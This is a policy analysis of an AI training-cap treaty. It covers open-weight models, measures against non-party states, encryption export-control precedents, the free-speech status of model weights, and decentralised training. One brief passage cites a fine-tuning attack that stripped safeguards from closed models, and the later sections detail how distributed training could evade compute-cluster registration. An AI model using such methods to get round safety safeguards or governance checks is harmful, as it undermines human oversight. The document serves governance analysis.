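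Purchasing rules can influence companies that have no government contracts. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, although no law required it to. If treaty members banned commercial hosting, the ban would need to cover products like Composer 2 that contain a modified version of the model. None of this would discourage the developer much, because it earns nothing directly from people who run the free copy.

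The House committees want a national programme to support American open models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. A good, safer American model could win over companies that use Chinese ones for their price and flexibility. It would not deter people who choose K3 for its ease of misuse, or stop the outside developer from publishing again.

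This option also conflicts with the treaty's training cap. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, no member could train a new model on K3's scale without an authorised exception. Members could instead publish a closed legacy model no more capable than K3, which would require no new training. The rival model would be safer than K3 only if its developer had filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and partial filtering can have a limited effect. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, but the model still solved 81 per cent of a set of difficult cyber problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

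**Defence.** Members can fix software flaws, secure hospitals and power networks, and stockpile vaccines without the non-party's cooperation. The Homeland Security Committee wants federal agencies to use advanced American models to find and repair vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has demonstrated Mythos to the committee for that purpose. These measures reduce the harm people can do with the published model, though it remains in use. The weak cyber scores in the British test suggest that defenders had some time before open models caught up with Mythos.

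**Lower limits for members.** If an outsider publishes a stronger base model, members need less additional training to build something dangerous, so the treaty may need a lower limit on post-training. The MIRI draft allows 10²³ FLOP, enough to train K3 on another 160 billion tokens. A limit ten times lower would still allow 16 billion. Three passes over the samples DeepSeek generated from R1 come to about 13 billion tokens. The lower limit would restrict large reinforcement-learning projects inside the treaty but still permit distillation on the scale DeepSeek used. It would not bind the outside developer.

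### The MIRI draft's measures against non-parties

The draft expects K3's home country to be a founding member, so the states outside the treaty would be weaker and have far fewer chips. In a LessWrong post about such states, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud access can succeed without every country joining.

The coalition would first try to attract members by offering access to its monitored computing clusters for beneficial uses and by giving poorer countries technical support and help with compliance costs. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The team expects old chips to wear out or become obsolete, so a non-party's stock would gradually lose its value. The draft's research ban would also apply to members' citizens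 abroad, so a developer could not escape it by moving, but it would not stop a non-party's own researchers.

For more serious cases, the draft provides for "protective actions", which escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. They apply to any state, member or not, that is credibly moving towards superintelligence. In extreme cases, the post allows for destroying models and development programmes.

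This might stop a secret project whose weights exist at one or two sites, but stopping a publication is much harder. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, so members relying on the announcement would have had eleven days to respond. Sanctions work far more slowly than that. Attacking the data centre after publication might prevent a successor, but it would risk a war over a model that people already have. Before acting, members would also have to agree that an open release counted as a move towards superintelligence.

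The team's precedents for dealing with states that seek dangerous technology, North Korea and Iran, are discouraging. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and repeated sabotage of Iran's programme has had no permanent result. Both programmes also depended on material and equipment that a state has to make or import, whereas a government that obtains a published model only has to build the cluster to run it.

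### Why the Montreal Protocol's trade rules fit chips better than weights

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for drawing outsiders into a treaty. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Every state had joined by 2009, partly because of these trade rules and partly because a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes and industry developed alternatives.

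The export ban also suits chips, because a country outside the treaty needs a continuing supply of them, just as it once needed refrigerants, and a few countries control production.

Trade restrictions like those on refrigerants translate badly to model weights. A downloaded model can be copied forever, so its users never need to buy more, as owners of refrigerant do when it leaks or wears out. K3's files also cross borders over the internet, where customs officers can't inspect them as they would a shipment of refrigerators. Trade restrictions work partly by threatening the seller's income, and a developer that gives its model away has less income to lose. Treaty members could block Moonshot's paid service, but this might encourage more of its customers to run the free weights themselves.

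The protocol's members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a controlled solvent, and decided that this was not feasible. An AI treaty would face a similar problem with software written with K3's help, because importers could not tell which model the programmer had used.

Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so a small country outside the Montreal Protocol could do only limited damage. But a single model published from even a small country can make its capability available to every state. An AI treaty would therefore need nearly every country able to train large models to join, whereas the protocol could tolerate a few holdouts while it grew.

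One part of Article 4 would be worth copying. It let a non-party trade as if it were a member if it could show that it was following the protocol's limits. An AI treaty could offer a country that does not want to join the same terms on chips as members, provided it submits its models for review before release. That would give the country a reason to accept the release rule while its developers still need hardware.

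### Would members stay while outsiders publish?

An openly released model gives a member less reason to leave the treaty than a secret one would, because the member can download it too. Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after launching each model, though it may also have used them internally before that. As long as outsiders publish their best models promptly, members will have access to models that are not far behind the best, even if they train none themselves.

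Members' companies would still lose business, because they would have to obey the cap while a foreign rival improved its models and gave them away. The American experience suggests that a government in this position would rather compete than restrict its own companies' choice of models. The House committees proposed public support for American open models, and the administration avoided rules that might anger industry. If the United States had been bound by a training cap in 2026, it would probably have faced strong pressure to relax the cap. However, a government that had joined the treaty out of fear of catastrophe might accept greater losses.

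The greater danger is that an outsider overtakes the members and then stops publishing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. So a treaty without China could come under severe strain in its first year, while a treaty with both countries would have time for chip controls to take effect.

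The MIRI draft's withdrawal terms could keep a wavering member in the treaty while the outside threat was small. But a government that expected a hostile state to overtake it within months would be more likely to break the treaty than wait out the twelve-month notice period. The MIRI team acknowledges that members may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not confident of stopping an outside project.

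Letting members' companies publish models no stronger than those already public would ease the commercial pressure, but it wouldn't help against a country outside the treaty whose next model will be stronger than any the members are allowed to train. While outside models remain weaker than the members' own closed ones, a member would gain little by leaving the treaty, and most would probably stay. Once an outside country looked likely to overtake them, members would decide whether to stay based mainly on whether they could still cut off its chip supply.

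## Encryption export controls: resistance to licensing publication

Free-speech law is one reason the United States has found it hard to ban Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. The closest precedent is a 1990s dispute over encryption software, which scrambles a message so only someone with the key can read it. The government required a licence to send such software abroad or post it online. Developers evaded the rule, worked from other countries and sued, and in 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions on published code.

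### How developers got around the controls

Until late 1996 the State Department kept encryption software on the US Munitions List, along with weapons. It feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use the software to hide their messages from American intelligence.

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, although a conviction would not have removed the copies already in circulation. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

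PGP's supporters also took advantage of looser export rules for print. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version's code and rebuilt the program from it. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), by 1999 printed source code needed no licence but the same code on a floppy disk did, and the government reserved the right to control print that a scanner could easily read. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who could export a textbook chapter on paper but needed a licence for an electronic copy containing the controlled code.

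Other developers worked outside the reach of American law. The OpenBSD project, based in Canada, built an operating system with strong encryption, and a German programmer wrote GNU Privacy Guard, a free replacement for PGP. A few skilled people with ordinary computers could do this work, so the American rules had little chance of keeping encryption from foreigners.

### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials told him he would need a licence for his academic paper, his source code and his instructions in plain English. He sued in February 1995. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists Zimmermann among the people who gave statements supporting him.

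In Bernstein's case, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing system was unconstitutional. Shortly before the second ruling, President Clinton had moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. The government's later brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, concedes that the Commerce rules kept largely the same licensing policy, although SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) describes them as having far fewer restrictions. Bernstein had to challenge the Commerce rules as well, and Patel ruled for him again in August 1997.

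In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision 2–1. The majority held that source code is expression when cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the argument that code loses its protection because it also makes a computer do something.

The licensing procedure failed because officials had almost unlimited discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The judges compared this with the conditions the Supreme Court set in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. Under those conditions, any restraint must last only for a short, fixed period, a court must review it quickly, and the censor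 must go to court and prove its case.

The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He accepted that Bernstein might have a claim about his own academic work, but not one that could invalidate the whole licensing system.

Even the majority called its holding narrow. It said that much software is surely not expressive, and it did not rule on object code, the version that a computer runs. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing, the government loosened the rules again, allowing people to post encryption source code without a licence if they notified the authorities. The case went back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

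The appellate opinion in *Bernstein*, often cited as the case that made code speech, is not binding. *Junger v. Daley* is binding within the Sixth Circuit, but it is less helpful to publishers. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said judges should consider the code's function. Under the court's test, a restriction can survive if, among other things, it furthers an important government interest. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

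### How far the comparison with weights holds

The spread of LLaMA showed that model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was. Foreign developers also supply weights, and a company that cannot publish in one country may see a rival publish in another.

The supply of strong models is much easier to control, however. Snuffle was one student's work, while training DeepSeek-V3 took nearly two months on 2,048 specialised chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Two governments could therefore supervise most of the places where anyone could train such a model, but they could never have supervised everyone able to write an encryption program. This is the main reason to expect a release rule to work better than the encryption controls did, though it applies much less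 to distillation, which can be done with sixteen chips, than to original training.

Moving abroad would also help a developer less if other countries with large clusters had joined the treaty. The developer of a large model would need a country with thousands of chips as well as different rules, whereas OpenBSD's programmers needed only different export rules.

The legal comparison is weaker too, because people neither write weights nor read them. Printed at 5,000 characters a page and the usual two characters per byte, DeepSeek-V3's weights would fill about 270 million pages, and nobody could learn anything by reading them. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to share ideas, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Salib, another legal scholar, stresses that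 AI systems learn their code and people don't program it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), co-written by MIRI, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Other scholars argue that the First Amendment protects language models. An article in Lawfare contends that these models are "pure speech" because they model expression, and that restrictions on them should face the strictest review. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' editorial choices about training data and guardrails. This argument concerns what models write, so it needs a further step to cover the weights. Even whether a model's answers are speech is unresolved. According to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), the first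 court to face that issue said it was "not prepared" to call them speech, and the case settled.

Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most users, who download a model to get work done. It is less convincing for researchers, who publish weights partly so that colleagues can check and build on their results. The *Bernstein* majority looked at how people in the field used source code, and a court could do the same for weights. It might then protect a scientist who shares a small experimental model while treating the release of a model like K3 as the distribution of a tool. That would suit a release rule with a high threshold.

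A treaty's cap on training compute would be easier to defend in court than its release rule. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* considers a legal limit on model size, whose defenders would say that it regulates computation rather than expression. The MIRI draft's ban on publishing certain research would be the hardest to defend, since the *Bernstein* majority warned that blocking the flow of scientific ideas strikes at the heart of the First Amendment.

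### Licensing procedures that might survive in court

Nobody knows how a court would classify weights, so a treaty's drafters would be wise to plan for a ruling that they are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends this for any licensing system for weights, whether or not they turn out to be speech. The defects that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules suggest what the licensing procedure would need.

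| Requirement | Encryption rules of 1996 | A release review that might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Clear criteria | National security and foreign policy interests | Named dangers, with tests and passing scores set in advance |
| A deadline | 90 days, then no limit once the President had the case | 60 days, with one extension of 30 |
| Access to a court | None | A hearing within days of a refusal, with dangerous evidence kept secret |
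| Burden of proof | On the applicant | On the government, which must ask a court to stop publication |

The last row would be difficult for a treaty because an American judge might disagree with the technical body's finding that a model had failed and let the company publish it. The Supreme Court's *Reid v. Covert* (1957) is the usual authority for the principle that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so the US government could not simply promise to obey the technical body. China has no comparable obstacle and would suspect bad faith if American courts kept letting companies publish models that had failed. The parties would need to agree beforehand on what happens after such a ruling. They might, for example, let the other side suspend its own release duties for models of the same strength.

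The government might not have to meet every condition. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the government need not bear the burden of going to court when a permit system ignores the content of speech, though the system still needs clear standards and judicial review. A limit based on FLOP would fit that description fairly well. The capability test that a release rule most needs, which measures what a model can explain about biological weapons, might not fit because it depends on the content of the model's answers. That makes it the most exposed to a legal challenge.

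Secret criteria would be risky under either approach. OpenAI did not tell METR what biology score would count as High. A government that similarly withheld its threshold from companies could hardly show that it was applying a fixed standard. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the subjects, the scoring method and the passing score.

Drafters could avoid some of these problems by making the release rule a condition of permission to train. A company that wanted an authorised exception to the cap would agree not to publish the resulting model without approval. A court might still object to the government requiring a company to give up a constitutional right in return for a permit, but the company would have accepted the condition before spending anything. This approach would not cover closed legacy models, whose owners need no new permit.

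*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether governments could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. The history of PGP suggests that any ban should be limited. A law that forbids only the first publication of a model above the threshold applies to a few companies that governments can identify. If it also forbids passing on copies, it turns thousands of ordinary users into offenders and still leaves the model in circulation. A ban on private use would be even harder to justify, and even the encryption controls did not bar Americans from using PGP at home. A ban limited to first publication can fail completely after a single violation, so most of the effort would have to go into review and security before release.

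### What companies said in Washington in 2026

Few in the industry asked for a licensing system like that of the 1990s, but the companies had different positions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the other signatories of the summer's open letter defended open models, while OpenAI's complaint was about its closed ones. SAN reports that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, with officials approving each customer's access, and that chief executive Sam Altman told staff he did not want to work this way in the long term. A company that lost access to Anthropic's models under the June directive sued the government.

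Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has taken part in both disputes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that in June Ball asked what facts would best show a court that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Ball thought the old slogan that code is speech would not be enough. In July, after K3's announcement, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in stronger ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that the government's allegations against Moonshot concerned fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not open weights.

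Ball's point about investment is plausible, since a company earns less from a model when customers can get a similar one free. His employer sells closed models, so it stands to gain if policymakers agree with him. But a treaty that caps training is meant to slow the development of stronger models, so its supporters could see less investment as a benefit.

### The advocates' case and the replies to it

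The case for open weights is strongest where it depends on what closed developers and governments have actually done.

Open weights allow independent scrutiny, because anyone who has them can study a model without asking its developer. METR, by contrast, had to submit its account of the gpt-oss review to OpenAI for approval. A treaty supporter would reply that the law could give qualified researchers access to closed weights at secure sites, with the right to publish what they find. That would help established institutes but not an unknown student with an unusual idea, and some important flaws may come to light only because many people are looking in different ways. Farahany, who writes on law and technology, recounts an argument that people worried about bias should favour openness, that people worried about catastrophe should favour closure, and that there is not enough evidence to settle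 the question either way.

Poorer states have an even better argument against licensing publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, whose author advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, and all other countries had 52. A government without large data centres can still download a small model and adapt it on ordinary servers. If it depends on a foreign service instead, its data leaves the country and another government can end its access, as the American order to Anthropic showed in June 2026.

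A treaty supporter can answer that models already public would stay available, and that small models with modest abilities would pass a review. According to the paper, countries without AI chips mostly need smaller versions that fit their hardware. These countries would still lack the strongest models, so the treaty would have to offer access that the host country could not withdraw at will. A promise by one company or one government would not be enough after the events of June.

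Poorer states are not alone in fearing concentrated control. If a few companies hold the only strong models, they can set prices, favour their own products and decide what users may ask. The Abundance Institute argues in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that free-speech law limits what the government can do about open models, and it also expects those models to increase competition. Farahany describes a related suspicion that some calls for regulation protect profitable businesses rather than the public.

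Publishing the weights does not distribute power evenly, though. Everyone gets the same file, but a company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies than a university with sixteen. If running many copies gives a decisive advantage, open release may leave the strongest actors ahead while arming the most reckless ones. A treaty supporter would deal with monopoly through rules on prices and access. That answer is reasonable only if somebody can enforce the rules against the companies and the governments that host them.

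*The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restriction can reduce safety. It predicts that people who lose access will turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and providers in less regulated countries, where authorities can see less of what they do. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

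This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that total risk rises. The smuggling case does not show how much larger the trade would have been without controls, and the survey covers office workers using commercial chatbots. Neither is evidence about what happens when a developer never publishes a dangerous model, because then there are no informal copies to use unless someone leaks it. The paper distinguishes a bare restriction from one that comes with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and predicts that the second would keep more activity in view, so its argument mainly supports providing such access.

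The paper also points out that closed models can lose their safeguards. The experiment with ten training examples also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than 20 cents. However, OpenAI could screen the training examples or withdraw the service.

A last argument is that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Mowshowitz answers that equal access is a bad outcome, and that a sensible policy would give defenders the better model. A treaty could do this by letting hospitals, software companies and power networks use a closed model for some time before any release. Small organisations would be the hardest to include, and they are often the last to repair their systems.

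### How a training cap changes these arguments

A training cap would greatly strengthen the argument about concentrated control. Today, a company or government that dislikes the terms of a closed model can try to train its own. Under the MIRI cap, it could not lawfully train a strong one, while the owners of legacy models could keep selling access to theirs. Their lead would rest on law as well as money and skill, and might last as long as the treaty. If the treaty also barred them from publishing the weights, nobody else could obtain those models.

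The cap would strengthen poorer states' case for the same reason. A country that might have built its own model in ten years would lose that prospect and have a greater need for published weights or guaranteed access. A higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would directly restrict fewer countries, but most could not afford to train near it anyway.

Two other arguments would weaken if the states with most of the chips joined the treaty. The argument that foreign suppliers make controls futile was right about encryption, but it depends on someone abroad being free to make the product. Users could still turn to less regulated places, but they would find fewer strong new models there. Both arguments would regain most of their strength if one capable country stayed outside the treaty and kept publishing models, as China did in 2026, when no treaty was in force.

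The case for immediate scrutiny would also weaken. Today a closed model may be obsolete before outside researchers have arranged access to it. If developers could not replace their best models every few months, researchers could study the same model for years under secure conditions, and a delay in publication would hinder them less. The need for scrutiny would not shrink, however, because more people would depend on the same few models for longer.

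If a treaty both capped training and restricted release, outsiders should therefore get more in return than they would under either rule alone. The treaty could require the owner of a closed model above the cap to sell access on equal terms to users in every member state, and to keep copies running in several countries so that no single government could cut off the others. If the model passed review, the owner could publish the weights instead. Companies would resist these terms, and inspectors would have more sites to guard against theft. But without the terms, people shut out of both training and access would have good reason to support a leak, or to pool their computers and train their own model.

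## Models trained by volunteers over the internet

People who are not allowed to download a strong model could try to train one together. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on computers in different countries, connected only by the internet, and published the results. Covenant-72B, the largest such model whose developers reported enough detail to check, took about half the compute that the MIRI draft would allow. These groups are far from matching the leading open models but close to exceeding a cap as low as MIRI's.

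### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, many chips each process part of a batch of text and calculate how the model's weights should change. They have to combine their results before starting the next batch, which happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each set of changes is about as large as the model itself. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and those between servers at tens of gigabytes per second. A home connection might upload a few hundred megabits per second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers.

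Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary training methods over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each update would take about eight days to send, and the run needs about 235,000 updates, so it would last about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

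1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy alone, on different text, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each sends the others only the difference between its new weights and the old ones.
4. The participants average these differences, update the shared model and begin again.

Participants who exchange updates every 500 steps send 500 times less data, and the DiLoCo team found only a small loss in performance. Later methods also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes making messages more than 146 times smaller by sending only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to 2 bits each. Participants added what they left out to later messages. In a typical round, they trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, over connections that many offices already have.

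The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and their average becomes less useful as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and that a simple extrapolation to 10,000 copies would require six times as much compute for the same result. Each participant also needs enough memory for the whole model. The company Pluralis avoids this requirement by splitting the model into stages. A participant with a gaming graphics card can hold one stage and pass compressed results to the next.

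### The largest runs

The usual formula gives the compute for each run:

INTELLECT-1: 6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Covenant-72B: 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the MIRI cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% |
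| Covenant-72B (2026) | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 3% |
| *DeepSeek-V3, trained in a data centre* | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 330% |

All four internet runs fall within MIRI's monitored band. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 took about 140 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these runs. Thirty organisations and individuals in five countries lent computers, with up to 112 H100s working at once. The organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience chose who could take part, while Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were open to anyone with suitable hardware.

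Some companies claim larger runs. 0G Labs (2026) states in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but gives no token count, so nobody can calculate the compute. 0G's own comparison describes this work as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a downloadable model. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the network behind Covenant-72B planned a trillion-parameter model, although the team that built Covenant-72B had left. In late July, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of such training, still gave the record to Covenant-72B.

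Covenant-72B performs about as well as good open models from 2023. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored lower than Llama 2 on five of the other six tests, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. Rakuten's model, built on the DeepSeek-V3 family, scored 85.3 on MMLU, though under different test conditions. Compute alone does not guarantee even Covenant-72B's level of performance, since an early version of Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing among the four answers.

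A single donor can help an open project more than a crowd of volunteers can. Marin, which publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works, is training a model on chips given by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) lists 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times the compute used for Covenant-72B and two and a half times the MIRI cap. Pre-training is due to end on 1 December 2026. Because a run like this depends on one large gift of computing, a treaty could stop it much more easily than a run over the internet.

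### How far volunteer training could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. At those rates volunteers would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can recruit enough computers to keep up the pace, and bases its estimate of the limit on two older networks:

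- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached a peak speed that would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.
- The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost around $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes from these examples that volunteer networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The Bitcoin comparison seems to overstate how much a banned network could grow. Bitcoin miners bought their machines because the network paid them, and treaty members could make such payments illegal.

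A treaty would also limit how much compute volunteers need to match closed developers, who would otherwise use more every year. Under MIRI's cap, a run with two and a half times the compute of Covenant-72B would be illegal, and one on the scale of Folding@home could exceed the cap twentyfold. Volunteers would be unlikely to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for years.

For now, volunteers would gain more by improving a published model than by training their own. Covenant-72B's chat version solved 26 per cent of the problems in MATH, a mathematics test. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 solved 94 per cent of a 500-problem selection from the same test. DeepSeek started from a base model that Alibaba had already trained, so generating R1's samples and fine-tuning on them took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

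Reinforcement learning also suits scattered computers better than pre-training does. Most of the work is generating answers, which each machine can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated answers that the company Prime Intellect used to improve an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Under a treaty, a volunteer group's results would therefore depend heavily on the best public base model. A release rule that kept stronger models private would limit these groups even if inspectors never found them.

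### The limit on small clusters

Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered, perform 15,840 trillion operations per second at their full rated speed. The time needed to reach each threshold is therefore:

10²² ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

Real training is slower. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, the same cluster would take three weeks to reach the monitored band and nearly six years to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit doesn't affect ordinary users. The limit works only if the owners of small clusters can't combine them.

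The draft treaty forbids volunteers to combine clusters without registering. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task over any network. INTELLECT-1, which used up to 112 H100s, would have been at seven times the limit. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out, a ban is not always enforceable, and an operator whose small cluster was found could deny that it belonged to anything larger. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because hardly any home has a connection that fast and they thought slower connections were impractical for training, but participants in INTELLECT-1 had at most 4 gigabits per second.

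*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) tests the draft by simulating training across many small sites. Rahman works at MIRI, which proposed the draft. The paper concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only clusters too small to require registration. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and $3.8 billion for the 10²⁶ threshold in a Californian law.

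The first figure is the most reliable because it concerns a run just over twice the size of Covenant-72B. The last comes from a simulation that extrapolates to far larger networks from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. It also assumes that the developer can find enough text and keep the project secret for up to two years, although Rahman finds that six months would be enough to exceed the thresholds.

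Rahman adds that such training could match current frontier models, but the simulation supports this only loosely. The network that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from a well-planned data-centre run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Rahman considers this downward adjustment too harsh in milder cases, because developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient to make it cheaper to run.

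### The new memory limit

In April 2026 MIRI changed its definition so that a cluster must also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Under the old definition, an unregistered cluster of these chips could hold a much larger model than sixteen H100s can, and larger models make scattered training more efficient.

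MIRI claims in its announcement that the change closes the loophole, nearly doubles the cost of secret frontier-scale training and forces a cheat to use five times as many sites. Rahman's paper also gives the factor of five, but it puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and says the limit makes cheating expensive, not impossible. Rahman's account is more convincing, because the limit makes little difference to a run just over MIRI's own cap, for which a handful of sites would be enough either way.

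The new limit may do more to control the use of published models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a cluster that held the whole model in chip memory would now have to be registered. DeepSeek-V3 needs only half the permitted memory, and users could compress K3 to fit within the limit, though this might reduce its quality.

Rahman also rates other ways to detect or prevent secret training across many sites:

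| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with checks on their location | High | Medium | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Yes |
| Limit on memory | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

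These are one researcher's judgements rather than test results, but the reasons for them are mostly good. Capping everyone's internet speed would heavily burden people who have nothing to do with AI. A chip register works well because distributed training wastes compute, so a developer who cheats needs more chips than an honest one and is more likely to be caught buying them.

Chips could confirm their location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is near the server. Most chips now in use lack this function and many could never gain it, so the method would not cover every chip until those wear out.

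Whistleblowers are most useful against large networks, where many people install and repair the equipment. MIRI assumes tens of thousands of sites in its announcement. That may be right for a frontier run, but few people would know about a project just above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The ban on research into decentralised training

The MIRI draft would also let its technical body prohibit research on decentralised training, because progress in this field makes the other limits harder to enforce. The papers on INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B could all become illegal to publish in a member state. But the methods they describe are already public, and Prime Intellect and Pluralis have also published their software, so a group could keep using today's methods no matter how strictly members enforced the ban.

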